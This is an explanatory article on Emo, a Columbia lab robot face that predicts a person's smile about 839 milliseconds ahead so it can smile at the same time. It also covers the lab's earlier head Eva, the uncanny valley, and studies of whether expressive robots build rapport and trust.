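# Emo, the robot face from Hod Lipson's lab that predicts a smile and returns it in time

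## What is Emo, and what problem was it built to solve?

Emo is a robotic head with a soft blue silicone face that smiles at the same moment as the person in front of it. To do this, it has to predict the smile a little over 0.8 seconds ahead. Engineers at Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab built the head, and Hu, Chen and colleagues described it in *Human-robot facial coexpression*, published in *Science Robotics* on 27 March 2024.

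The paper has seven authors. Yuhang Hu, who led the work, was then a doctoral student in the lab, which is directed by Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering. In the university's announcement, *Robot, can you say 'Cheese'?*, Evarts (2024) names the National Science Foundation and Amazon as funders and writes that the lab had worked on expressive faces for more than five years. Emo has 26 actuators under its skin, motors that each move one part of the face or neck. They give the robot 26 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move.

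By 2024, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made robots much better at talking, but robots' faces were still stiff. Hu and his coauthors saw two obstacles. A face capable of many expressions needs a lot of small machinery beneath a flexible skin, which is hard to build. The robot must also choose an expression, and do so early enough for it to look natural.

The second obstacle, which predates the chatbots, was that programmers usually set a robot's facial expressions by hand. Rawal and Stock-Homburg (2021), in *Facial emotion expressions in human-robot interaction*, surveyed research from 2000 to 2020 and found that most robots could make basic expressions, but few studies had robots produce them automatically. Programs were better at reading human faces, though those that did well on standard collections of pictures did less well on live people.

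### Copying a smile and sharing one

A robot that reads a face and copies it performs facial mimicry, so its expression comes after a delay. Coexpression means making the same facial expression as another person at the same moment, which requires predicting it. For example, someone listening to a friend's story may see the ending coming and start to grin just as the friend does. A listener who can't follow the story and is only being polite has to wait for the friend to grin and then copy it, and the friend may well notice.

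Hu and his coauthors make a similar argument. They write that delayed mimicry "looks disingenuous", whereas a simultaneous smile feels more genuine because timing it requires correctly inferring the other person's emotional state. This fits the friends at the café better than it fits Emo, because the listener knows when to smile from following the story, while Emo relies on small facial movements that precede a smile. Those movements could be enough to get the timing right without showing whether the person is amused, embarrassed or just courteous, so people may wrongly take the shared smile as a sign of understanding.

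Most humanoid robots lag noticeably before they return a smile, often because they are imitating the person's face in real time, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile — and smile back*. Commenting on the study in that article, Chaona Chen, a human-robot interaction researcher at the University of Glasgow, said that many people are disappointed by how limited a social robot is when they first meet one, and that better real-time expression matters. Faster computing shortens the lag but cannot remove it, because a robot has to detect an expression before it can copy it.

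### A robot that learns its own face

Emo must also be able to produce the smile it predicts, and for this it relies on self-modeling, an idea Lipson has pursued for years with quite different machines. A self-model is a robot's learned model of how its own motor commands change its body. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* that a robot with a self-model can work out the results of several possible movements without trying them. Engineers normally supply this knowledge by writing a simulator of the machine. Lipson's lab instead has the robot move at random in front of cameras and learn from the recordings. Columbia Engineering reported that one of the lab's robot arms took about three hours to learn what space its body filled. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a single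 ordinary camera, where the earlier method had needed five depth cameras, and their arm could correct its self-model after they fitted it with a bent part. They compare the process to a person looking in a mirror, but concede that robots remain limited compared with the complex cognition of living beings. Emo's self-model only has to cover its face, connecting the motors under the skin with how the face looks, so that the robot can start from a wanted expression and find the commands that produce it.

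### Eva, the lab's earlier face

Before Emo, the lab had built an expressive robot head called Eva. In *The Robot Smiled Back*, the university's account of that project, Evarts (2021) traces the idea to Lipson noticing that the robots in his lab had plastic googly eyes. He then saw restocking robots in a grocery store with name badges, one in a knitted cap. He wondered whether to give a robot an expressive face, since people were already dressing robots up as colleagues.

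Zanwar Faraj, an undergraduate, led the students who built the machinery. Faraj, Selamet and colleagues published the plans so that other researchers could make a fairly cheap copy (*Facially expressive humanoid robotic face*, 2020). The adult-sized head has 25 artificial muscles, 12 of them in the face, and can shift the skin by up to 15 millimeters. Chen, Hu and colleagues then redesigned the head as Eva 2.0 and wrote the software that let it imitate people (*Smile Like You Mean It*, 2021). Motors at the back of the skull pull nylon cords attached to small patches of fabric on the inside of the soft skin, deforming different regions of the face. Because each cord runs through a smooth tube, the skin moves in proportion to the turn of the motor, which makes the face easier to control.

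No dataset existed for directly teaching a network to turn a human smile into motor commands. That would have required thousands of human expressions, each paired with the commands that reproduce it on the robot, and making those pairs by hand would have taken extensive trial and error. Chen and his coauthors split the problem in two so that the robot could generate all the training data itself, without human labeling. They set Eva's ten facial motors to random positions 16,000 times, each time storing the motor settings, a photograph of the robot's face, and its facial landmarks, which are points tracked in an image, such as the corners of the mouth, whose positions describe an expression.

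In use, the system works through a chain of steps:

- Landmark software finds 53 points on the face of the person in view.
- A rescaling step fits those points to the range that the same points cover on the robot's face, so that a wide human grin becomes a wide grin by Eva's standards.
- A first network draws a picture of Eva making that expression.
- A second network, the inverse model, takes the picture and returns the motor commands that produce it, choosing one of five positions for each motor.

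In tests with real photographs of Eva, the inverse model picked the right motor position 76 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. When it worked instead from images generated by the first network, as it must in the full system, accuracy fell to about 55 percent. That still narrowly beat every alternative the team tried, including a single network trained to go straight from landmarks to motors, which reached 53 percent. The stronger evidence for using two stages is that the errors were clearly smaller. Chen and his coauthors also ran the system on the physical robot with 380 frames of human expressions, taken from a research database and online videos, and Eva's landmarks ended up closer to the human ones than a random baseline did. These tests measured only geometry and motor settings, and the team did not ask people what they thought of the face.

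The little evidence on that point came from inside the lab. Recalling a day when Eva suddenly smiled at him, Lipson told Evarts, "I knew it was purely mechanical, but I found myself reflexively smiling back." He is not a neutral witness, but the remark shows what the lab was trying to achieve.

Eva responded within 0.18 seconds, but it could only mimic, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledged. They described imitation as a step on the way and wrote that a social robot will also need to react appropriately, which requires some grasp of the other person's emotions, desires and intentions. They suggested adding speech, since the context of a conversation influences people's expressions. Rawal and Stock-Homburg use psychologists' distinction between parallel empathy, in which one person shows the same emotion as another, and reactive empathy, in which one person responds to the other's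 emotion, perhaps with concern at someone's fear. Like Eva, Emo can produce only an outward version of parallel empathy. Coexpression corrects the timing of the matching expression but doesn't determine whether matching is the right response.

### The uncanny valley and the blue face

Both heads are blue to avoid the uncanny valley, the unease people report at a figure that looks almost but not quite human. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese engineering professor, proposed the idea in a 1970 essay for an oil company's magazine. He told Kageki (2012), in the interview *An Uncanny Mind*, that it came from his childhood dislike of wax figures and the similar feeling that early electronic prosthetic hands gave him. His chart plots people's affinity for a robot against its likeness to a human. Affinity rises at first, drops sharply when the likeness is close but imperfect, and recovers only near the fully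 human end. Mori had no data for the curve and called it advice to designers more than a scientific statement. He advised them to stop at the first peak, with a robot that is appealing but clearly a robot.

Later researchers have tried to make this more exact. Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, assume that an observer carries one expectation of how human a robot looks and another of how human a person looks. If *y* is the human likeness of the face on view, the affinity *A* that the observer feels is

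*A*(*y*) = *P*(robot | *y*) · ln *p*(*y* | robot) + *P*(human | *y*) · ln *p*(*y* | human)

Each logarithm measures how well the face fits one of the two categories, and the probability in front of it is the observer's estimate that the face belongs to that category. A face halfway between the two fits neither well, so affinity drops, creating the valley. A fuller version of the model accounts for movement by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between how human a robot looks and how human its motion is.

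Their experiment supports part of this. Volunteers rated pictures that morphed from a robot into a person, and those who had just seen a sharp picture of a robot found robot-like faces more familiar than those who had seen a blurred one did. Contrary to another prediction, a vaguer idea of what robots look like did not make the in-between faces any more welcome. The pictures did not move, so the evidence for a penalty for mismatched motion comes from simulations and other researchers' findings.

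Hu's explanation of Emo's looks follows Mori's advice. He told Science News that if people think a robot is meant to look human, they will always find some difference. A rubbery blue face without hair lets them think of it as "a new species" instead. The lab had also made Eva a bodiless head with an exposed skull and blue skin so that nobody would mistake it for a person. Boyuan Chen told Inverse that the lab's fondness for the film *Avatar* was another reason for the color.

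It is less clear whether the blue skin works as intended. In *Expression-matching robot will haunt your dreams*, TechRadar's reviewer admired the engineering but thought "eerie" too weak a word for Emo's expressions, pointing to a head shape, eyes and skin that all resemble a human's. That is only one person's reaction, but Honda's model suggests why blue skin might not be enough. Emo pairs a face that signals "robot" with movements modeled on people, and in the model that kind of mismatch counts against a robot. Better timing could reduce the awkwardness people feel if, as Science News suggested, some of it comes from late reactions.

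The lab's ambition has changed since then. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), Hu says the group is "close to crossing the uncanny valley", a risk Mori told designers not to take.

### What Emo lacked in 2024

When the paper came out, Emo could frown and raise its eyebrows as well as smile, but it had no voice, and its lips were not ready for speech. Hu told Science News that robots tend to move only their jaws when they talk, and that people lose interest as soon as they see this.

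Emo also did not understand the conversation. It responded only to the other person's face, not to their words. Someone who described a bad week with a brave smile would have got a well-timed smile back, even though that might have been the wrong response. The team was working to connect Emo to a language model like ChatGPT, which would let it speak and anticipate expressions from a person's words as well as their facial movements.

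In January 2026 the lab published a second *Science Robotics* paper, on a face with 26 motors. The face learned to move its mouth in time with speech and song after the researchers showed it videos of people talking and singing. Lipson called this robot Emo too in The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*, and described it as "far from perfect". It had trouble with "B" and with puckered sounds such as "W", and it matched its lips to the audio without any information about what the words meant.

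## How does Emo predict a smile and produce it in time?

Emo uses two neural networks. The conversant model predicts the expression the other person is about to make from the first small movements of their face. The inverse model then turns that expression into motor commands, as its counterpart did on Eva.

### The head

Press reports differ on which parts give Emo its 26 degrees of freedom. Quartz lists 26 motors and another 26 actuators, but the actuators are motors, so Quartz probably counted the same parts twice. Three motors move the neck. Most of the others are in matching positions on the left and right sides of the face, though the jaw motor is an exception.

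About 30 magnets hold the silicone skin in place, so the lab can replace a worn skin or fit one with a different look. A new skin may stretch differently, in which case the robot would probably have to learn its face again.

Each of Emo's pupils contains a high-resolution color camera, so the robot appears to make eye contact with a person while it collects the images it needs.

### Learning its own face

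The researchers trained the inverse model much as they had trained Eva's. They put Emo in front of a camera, sent random commands to its motors for a few hours and stored each command with a picture of the face it produced. The notes to the team's data deposit, Hu and colleagues' *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (2024), describe the same camera model and picture size that the lab had used for Eva.

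The inverse models in the deposit convert facial landmarks directly into motor commands, whereas Eva's system generated an image as an intermediate step. Skipping the image saves computing time, although the direct method was slightly less accurate in Eva's tests.

Emo made symmetrical expressions during this training because Hu and colleagues expected these to cover most situations and allow a smaller model. Suppose, for illustration, that a face has ten motors on each side and each motor has five possible positions. If all 20 motors move independently, there are 5²⁰ possible combinations, or about 95 trillion. If each motor on the left matches the one opposite it, there are 5¹⁰, or just under ten million. A few hours of random movement would cover only a small part of either total, but the network has far fewer combinations to fill in when the face is symmetrical.

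Emo never practiced smirking or raising one eyebrow, so it would probably answer a person's crooked grin with an even one. According to Quartz, the hardware can make less symmetrical expressions, so the limit comes from the training.

### Forecasting the other person's face

The team trained the conversant model on videos of people making facial expressions. This network also works with landmarks. The sample input in the deposit covers nine successive frames of video, with the horizontal and vertical positions of 113 landmarks in each:

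9 frames × 113 landmarks × 2 coordinates = 2,034 numbers

The network uses these numbers to predict another set of landmarks, those of the expression the person will reach. Each training example pairs some early frames with the landmarks of the expression that followed. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to those later landmarks.

A single frame would often be ambiguous, because slightly raised mouth corners might be the start of a smile or how that person's mouth looks at rest. Nine frames show whether the corners are moving, and how fast. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, they span a little over a quarter of a second. In *Teaching robots the art of human social synchrony*, the commentary printed with the paper, Jack (2024) also gives rising mouth corners as an example of an early sign. She adds that the system needs little computing power, which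 leaves more for speech and listening.

Smiles suit this kind of prediction because they take time to form. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* divides an expression into an onset, while the muscles are still moving; an apex, when the expression holds steady; and an offset, as the face relaxes. A genuine smile lasts 0.5 to 4 seconds in total and tends to build more slowly than a posed one, so Emo may have less time to predict a posed smile.

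### What the 839 milliseconds measure

Emo predicts a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiles. The network needs some movement to work from, so it can predict the smile only after the face has begun to change. The 839 milliseconds presumably end when an onlooker would recognize a smile.

The robot needs this lead because every step between seeing and smiling takes time. The delays below are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of Emo:

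- The camera and landmark software take 60 milliseconds.
- The two networks take 40 milliseconds.
- The motors take 300 milliseconds to pull the skin into a smile.

These add up to 400 milliseconds. A robot that waits for a recognizable smile would finish its own smile 400 milliseconds late. If the last frame it needs arrives 839 milliseconds ahead, it has time to spare:

839 − (60 + 40 + 300) = 439 milliseconds

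To smile together with the person, the robot has to wait those 439 milliseconds. The spare time also helps when a smile develops quickly. With only 300 milliseconds of warning, the robot would be 100 milliseconds late, still much better than the 400 it would be with no warning.

Emo predicts a smile 839 milliseconds ahead and adjusts its face "to smile simultaneously," according to a sentence from the researchers quoted by TechRadar. Some coverage misread the figure. Popular Science's headline, *A robot named 'Emo' can out-smile you by 840 milliseconds*, presents it as the robot's head start in smiling, while the article presents it as a reaction time, with Emo responding "within about 840 milliseconds." A robot that smiled that far ahead of people would have failed at coexpression, and a reaction time of 840 milliseconds would be much slower than Eva's 180. The university's announcement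 may have added to the confusion, since Evarts opens it by asking readers to imagine a robot that smiles at them first.

People take about a second to return a smile. Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024), in *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, recorded pairs of students talking on five-minute video calls. On average, the students returned a genuine smile 939 milliseconds after it began and a polite one after 1,413 milliseconds. Even the robot in the example that copies a smile 400 milliseconds late is quick by that standard. Two people sometimes smile at almost the same time, and Heerey and colleagues attribute this to both of them anticipating the smile. Emo is built to reproduce those moments, although much of the smiling in ordinary conversation is less closely timed.

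### How often the prediction is right

Science News reports that Emo learned from nearly 800 videos and that the team then ran thousands of tests on hundreds of others. Emo predicted the right expression and made it in sync with the person more than 70 percent of the time. That figure covers facial expressions in general, so the rate for smiles alone could be higher or lower. The tests used recordings, and programs that read faces have tended to do worse with live people.

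Suppose Emo shares 70 percent of a person's smiles, and the person smiles 20 times in a ten-minute conversation. Emo would share 14 smiles and miss six. If each smile is an independent trial, the chance of sharing five in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If people notice misses, most would notice one within the first few minutes.

Emo could also smile when no smile is coming. A 70 percent success rate does not measure how often this happens, and the videos may not show it either, because they were of people making expressions. In conversation, people are usually not about to smile, so the robot has many more chances to make this mistake.

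To see the effect, assume that Emo makes one prediction every second, or 600 in ten minutes. It catches 70 percent of real smiles, and it wrongly predicts a smile in 5 percent of the seconds when none is coming. The results then depend heavily on how often the person smiles:

| Smiles by the person in ten minutes | Smiles Emo shares | False alarms | Share of Emo's smiles that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
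| 60 | 42 | 27 | 61% |
| 20 | 14 | 29 | 33% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 30 | 11% |

The network is equally good at predicting smiles in every row. Most of Emo's smiles are right with a cheerful person, but with a serious one it would spend much of the conversation smiling when the person doesn't. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to below 0.3 percent for nine in ten of its smiles to be right with a person who smiles 20 times.

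Emo could make fewer false predictions by requiring stronger evidence before moving, but it would then miss more real smiles. It could also use part of its spare time, which was 439 milliseconds in the timing example, to check that the smile is still building. How much this would help depends on how often a face starts to smile and then stops.

Mistakes with other expressions could do more harm. The researchers, quoted in Popular Science, advise caution in copying a pout or a frown because people could take it as mockery.

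### Predicting a smile without knowing the feeling

Emo's design is evidence against the claim in *Human-robot facial coexpression* that a well-timed shared smile requires correctly inferring the other person's emotional state. The conversant model learns only from facial landmarks paired with later landmarks, so it can succeed by predicting the shape of a face without inferring an emotion.

The claim is more plausible for two people who can both follow the conversation. Quartz quotes the researchers as writing that two people who smile simultaneously can "likely" infer each other's mental state in advance.

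The network might pick up emotion indirectly, from the way a smile forms. Heerey and colleagues describe genuine smiles as using both the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth and the one around the eyes, while polite smiles use only the first and form more quickly. Nine frames of landmarks could contain information about both the eyes and the speed of the smile.

However, the eyes are an unreliable guide to what a smiling person feels. *No smile like another*, a study of how well adults of different ages read smiles, used 80 clips of people smiling while someone accused them unfairly, while they watched something amusing, or while they posed on request. The people reported different feelings in the three situations, but the muscle around the eyes did not reliably distinguish their smiles. People also smile to hide negative feelings. *Methodological Variations to Explore Conflicting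 Results in the Existing Literature* notes that traces of the hidden emotion can show as very brief movements. Even if Emo's cameras caught such a movement, the training data would not connect it with a feeling.

People can also feel good without smiling much. For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive part of the expression for only eight of the emotions, including elation. Nine others, such as interest and determination, did not significantly involve smiling, and the remaining five had no particular facial movements. The analysis corrects for how often people smile in general, so an interested person may still smile now and then. But someone could be absorbed in a conversation without smiling, and Emo would then have no smile to predict.

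A fairer description is that Emo infers an expression. To show that it infers the feeling behind the expression, researchers would have to test it on smiles that look alike but come from different feelings, such as amusement and embarrassment, and find that it can tell them apart.

### From a human face to a robot's

Predicting the right landmarks still leaves the problem of moving them to a differently shaped face. For Eva, Chen and colleagues rescaled each landmark coordinate with a simple formula:

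*R* = *R*min + (*H* − *H*min) × (*R*max − *R*min) / (*H*max − *H*min)

Here *H* is a landmark's position on the human face and *R* is its position on the robot's. The minimum and maximum values mark the range that each landmark covers in sample pictures of people and of the robot. If the height of a mouth corner runs from 0 to 20 pixels in people and from 0 to 10 in the robot, a human value of 15 becomes 7.5.

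People's faces differ even at rest, so someone whose mouth corners naturally sit at 15 pixels would make the robot look as if it were smiling. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots*, argue that landmark methods in general, including Emo's, can mistake the shape of a face for an expression. In one of their examples, the landmarks of a happy broad face are further from those of a happy narrow face than from those of the same broad face when angry.

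Their solution is a network that produces separate descriptions of the expression, face shape and head pose in a picture. It learns by feeding these descriptions into a standard 3D model of the human head and comparing the landmarks of the resulting face with those in the original picture. The robot receives only the expression description. Across different people with happy faces, this description varied less than landmarks did, with a score of 4.9 against 7.5. For sad faces, it barely improved on landmarks.

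Chen, Gao and colleagues also criticize how Emo's inverse model learns. They write that it minimizes the error in the motor commands, although a small error in a command can make a visible difference to the face. They therefore add a second penalty:

loss = (error in the commands)² + (error in the resulting expression)²

Another network estimates the expression the commands will produce. On their robot Pengrui, which has 32 actuators, the mean squared error in the commands was 0.042, compared with 0.101 for a method that looked up the closest training example. This supports their system as a whole, but they did not test a landmark method like Emo's on the same robot, so the size of the advantage over Emo is unknown. They leave studies of how people perceive the robot's expressions to future work.

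In *ROSE*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) control the robot without landmarks. Their system learns from videos of real people, digital characters and a robot, and separates each face's identity from its movement. It describes the movement as a mixture of basic motions common to all three kinds of face. A smile should then have a similar description on any of them, and a second network converts that description into commands for the robot's 34 actuators. That network learned from 129,431 frames of the robot moving at random, much as Emo's inverse model did.

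The direct route is also faster, running at 60 frames per second instead of 15, because it skips generating an image, finding landmarks and fitting them to the robot. This cuts the time between frames from about 67 milliseconds to 17. When both methods ran on the same robot, viewers rated ROSE's expressions 3.41 for realism on a five-point scale, compared with 2.98 for the Columbia lab's own lip-motion method, from Hu, Lin and colleagues' *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*.

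Pengrui copies an existing expression, and ROSE generates expressions from text or speech. Neither predicts what the other person's face is about to do. Either could in principle replace Emo's inverse model, but the conversant model would then have to learn to predict that system's descriptions of expressions instead of landmarks.

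## Does a shared smile build rapport with a robot?

Rapport is the sense of mutual attention and ease between two parties in conversation, and Emo's builders expect shared smiles to create it. In the university's announcement, Hu says that real-time coexpression improves the quality of an interaction and "helps in building trust between humans and robots." He also told Science News that later versions could offer connection to lonely people, and he imagined trading jokes and complaints with Emo while working late in the lab.

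Lipson argues that robots lack nonverbal communication. In a radio segment carried by WPSU (2024), after the host noted how far robots' speech had come, Lipson said people communicate "in much more sophisticated ways through body language and through facial expressions." He and Hu also believe that a late smile can backfire.

Lipson also cites his own reaction. "I'm a jaded roboticist, but I smile back at this robot," he told New Scientist in 2024, as quoted in Landymore's *Alarming Robot Anticipates Your Smile, Returns Horrific Imitation*. He said almost the same in Columbia Engineering's 2026 announcement, and he had described smiling back at Eva years earlier. Landymore, however, saw a grimace in New Scientist's video of Emo.

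These remarks combine three separate claims: that Emo smiles on time, that people like it more as a result, and that they trust it more. The 2024 results on prediction and timing are relevant only to the first. Liking and trust also don't always go together, since someone might enjoy a robot's company and still ignore its advice.

### The experiment Jack proposed

Rachael Jack, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, explains in her commentary that timing matters because people in conversation coordinate their nods, smiles, gestures and speech. Each person has to take in the other's words, tone, face and gestures while planning exactly when and how to respond. People take turns this way in every language, spoken or signed, and robots that can't do it seem stilted.

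In turn-taking, a good listener predicts when the speaker will finish and replies then. Emo also predicts, but it makes the expression at the same time as the person, so evidence that smooth turn-taking helps a conversation does not establish that simultaneous smiles do. Emo also works with facial expressions alone, and Jack points out that people combine these with "uhms," averted gazes, long blinks and hand gestures.

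Jack thinks Emo's skills could "radically improve trust and rapport building," but that their success depends on how people perceive them. She leaves open whether people would feel trust and empathy or sense that something is still off. To find out, she proposes varying one feature of Emo's expressions at a time, such as when a smile starts or which facial movements it contains, and measuring how much people trust the robot or engage with it. Researchers could use the results to adjust the robot for particular uses or cultures.

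One version of this experiment might have Emo start its smile 400 milliseconds before the person's, at the same moment, or 400 milliseconds after. Emo could produce all three timings because it predicts smiles well in advance. Each smile could come with or without movement around the eyes, giving six conditions, and a seventh group would meet a robot that never smiles. If people took more advice from the robot that smiled at the same moment than from the one that smiled late, that would support Hu's claim. If they trusted both equally, and more than the unsmiling robot, then smiling would help but predicting the smile would have no further benefit.

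### People smile back at robots they find creepy

Lipson's reaction to Emo is common. In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* (2014), Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues tested whether people spontaneously copy the expressions of an android modeled on Albert Einstein. They placed electrodes over the participants' cheek muscle used in smiling and brow muscle used in frowning.

In the first experiment, students watched videos of the android and of a real person making the same expressions. The researchers recruited 48 students and analyzed data from 29, after excluding those whose recordings were corrupt, who knew the android or the person, or who had guessed the experiment's purpose. The students copied the person's smiles and frowns. Only those who had rated the android as relatively humanlike copied its smiles, and only weakly.

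The effect was much stronger in the second experiment, where students sat opposite the android itself. Cheek muscle activity followed the android's smile in 18 of the 19 students analyzed, and brow muscle activity followed its frown in 11. Their responses trailed the android's movements by 1.18 seconds on average.

A separate group of students who met the android rated its creepiness 6.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9. They scored it close to 1 out of 10 for having intentions, feelings and other mental states. The muscle recordings came from different students, so there is no way to match each person's smile with their opinion. Even so, if nearly everyone smiles back at an android that most people find creepy and mindless, Lipson's smile is weak evidence that he likes Emo and even weaker evidence that he trusts it.

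Hsu, Kelbakh and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry*, found the same tendency with a childlike android called Nikola. In their study, 26 adults in Kyoto watched Nikola perform live on a screen while software scored the movements of their faces and Nikola's. The participants began to copy Nikola's smile about 400 milliseconds after it started.

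The reflex to return a smile would complicate a live test of Emo. Suppose Emo smiles by mistake and the person smiles back half a second later. A camera would record two smiling faces, and a loose scoring rule would count the mistake as a correct prediction.

Hsu and colleagues used Granger causality, which tests whether one face's recent movements improve a forecast of the other's, beyond what the other face's own movements predict. The android Nikola followed a fixed program, so any influence had to run from Nikola to the person. Emo responds to the person, so its smile could improve the forecast simply because it reflects early signs of the person's own smile. Researchers could distinguish this from Emo's influence on the person by also having Emo smile at random moments and counting how often people smile back.

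### Do responsive expressions make a robot seem more empathetic?

A small study, *Fluid-Xpress* (Kang, Alitai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people think better of a robot that responds to their faces. Its system was designed to fix the awkward pause while a language model generates a robot's reply, when the robot's face usually stays still. The system checks the person's face about once a second and changes the robot's expression without waiting for the language model. The expressions mirror positive feelings, show support for negative ones and are meant to calm a person who is agitated.

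Eight female university students talked with a robot running this system and with one running Xpress, an earlier program for generating expressions. The order varied between students. Each test included five minutes of free conversation and five minutes of talking about a recent frustration.

The test statistics imply that all eight students agreed more strongly that the Fluid-Xpress robot adjusted its expression to theirs, and that seven gave it a higher score for empathy while the eighth scored both systems equally. The typical gain in empathy was small, at 0.29 points on a five-point scale. A mood questionnaire also favored the new system, but the students' ratings of how pleasant they felt did not differ significantly.

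Kang and colleagues list the small sample, similar participants and short conversations as limitations. They also did not ask about trust. The study is further limited as evidence about Emo because the new system reacts to expressions that have already appeared. Any gain in empathy therefore came without coexpression, and some of it may have come from expressions that did not match the student's.

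In one conversation, a student said she was fine while looking sad. The robot remarked that she seemed a bit down and asked if she wanted to talk about it. The system scores how positive a person's words and facial expression are, and flags a possible hidden emotion when the two scores differ by more than 0.5. Emo, as built in 2024, would have analyzed only her face.

### Does an expressive robot earn more trust?

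The most detailed evidence on trust comes from a study with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to mistakes by an expressive robot and by a motionless one.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it spoke the same words but kept still.

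Each man had three sessions with Pepper, each starting with four minutes of casual conversation. He then imagined being stranded on an island and chose one of three survival items, and Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. Pepper made sense in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself.

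The researchers measured trust by giving the men questionnaires and counting how often they changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also recorded activity at the front of the brain with a wearable light sensor and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

Once Pepper started making errors, its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. The men engaged more with the expressive robot, but they still lost trust in it.

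The team's universities disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply with both versions, but that the decline affected the men's decisions only when the robot was expressive. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, an article for general readers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled the errors.

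The best-supported finding is that errors damage trust in both kinds of robot. The evidence that they do more damage with the expressive robot rests partly on a chain of statistical links that appeared only with that robot. Closer coordination between two areas at the front of the brain predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the oxytocin as a sign of vigilance, but these analyses were exploratory and each group had only about 25 men. The errors also came in the last session, when the men may have been tired. Further checks that varied the order gave what the researchers call small support for the oxytocin pattern.

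Pepper's expressiveness came from gestures, gaze and short replies, so the study offers little evidence about smiles and none about whether they should be simultaneous. It does show that people can lose trust in a robot and still find it engaging. This matters for Emo because a robot that predicts smiles will sometimes smile when it shouldn't. Smiling at the wrong moment during small talk is probably less offensive than interrupting, but smiling during a story about a funeral could be worse.

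Ewart de Visser, a coauthor of the study, told George Mason University that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized." By that standard, researchers who found that people trust Emo more when it shares their smiles would still need to check whether that trust matches how reliable the robot is.

### Teaching the face to talk

The Creative Machines Lab did ask people to judge its next project, the talking face it described in January 2026. Hu and colleagues gave the face's mouth ten degrees of freedom: four at the corners, three in the upper lip, two in the lower lip and one in the jaw. Unlike Eva's cords, which could only pull on the skin, the new mechanism can also push, which helps the lips pucker and close tightly.

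Columbia Engineering describes the robot as learning from hours of YouTube videos of people. The paper describes a less direct method, based on the robot's own movements and synthesized video of its face:

- As with Eva and Emo, the team records random movements and their motor commands, this time in 20,000 frames.
- A program called Wav2Lip takes an audio recording of speech and generates a video in which the robot appears to say the words.
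- A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them, reduces each real or synthesized frame to 16 numbers.
- For each synthesized frame, the system finds the real frame with the most similar numbers and borrows its motor commands. Four rounds of this produce movements that look like speech.
- Another network, the facial action transformer, learns to turn the compressed frames into smooth commands. It takes the two previous commands into account, which reduces jitter.

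If *L*′ stands for the 16 numbers of a synthesized frame and *L* for those of a real one, the matching step picks the real frame with the smallest distance:

‖*L*′ − *L*‖ = √[(*L*′₁ − *L*₁)² + … + (*L*′₁₆ − *L*₁₆)²]

The transformer's training also adds a penalty when the lips fail to close for sounds such as "b," "p" and "m," because viewers easily notice a gap.

The team tested the system on three sentences written by ChatGPT. They measured the mean squared difference between compressed frames of the robot's movements and of the synthesized video, so a lower score means a closer match. Two of the five baselines shifted the timing to test the effect of a delay. The others matched frames by their landmarks, opened the jaw according to the loudness of the voice, or chose commands at random.

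| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's method | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Timing shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Timing shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.361 | 0.302 | 0.297 |
| Closest landmarks | 0.401 | 0.371 | 0.390 |
| Random commands | 0.537 | 0.549 | 0.577 |
| Jaw follows loudness | 0.627 | 0.764 | 0.828 |

The paper gives the shorter shift as 0.33 seconds in one place, but the table and the description of the test both give 0.033 seconds, about one frame of video. The small errors fit 0.033 better. A delay of one frame roughly quadrupled the error.

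Landmarks did badly because they record only the outline of the lips. An open mouth can have almost the same outline whether or not the teeth are showing, but seeing the teeth helps a viewer tell an "f" from an "a." Landmarks may be good enough for a smile but too coarse for speech, which limits how far the lab could extend Emo's 2024 system.

The lab's method also handled ten languages that were not in its training data, with average errors within the range for English. But all these scores favor the method somewhat, because they use the same kind of compressed picture that the system learned to match, so people's judgments are a useful check.

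### What the viewers were judging

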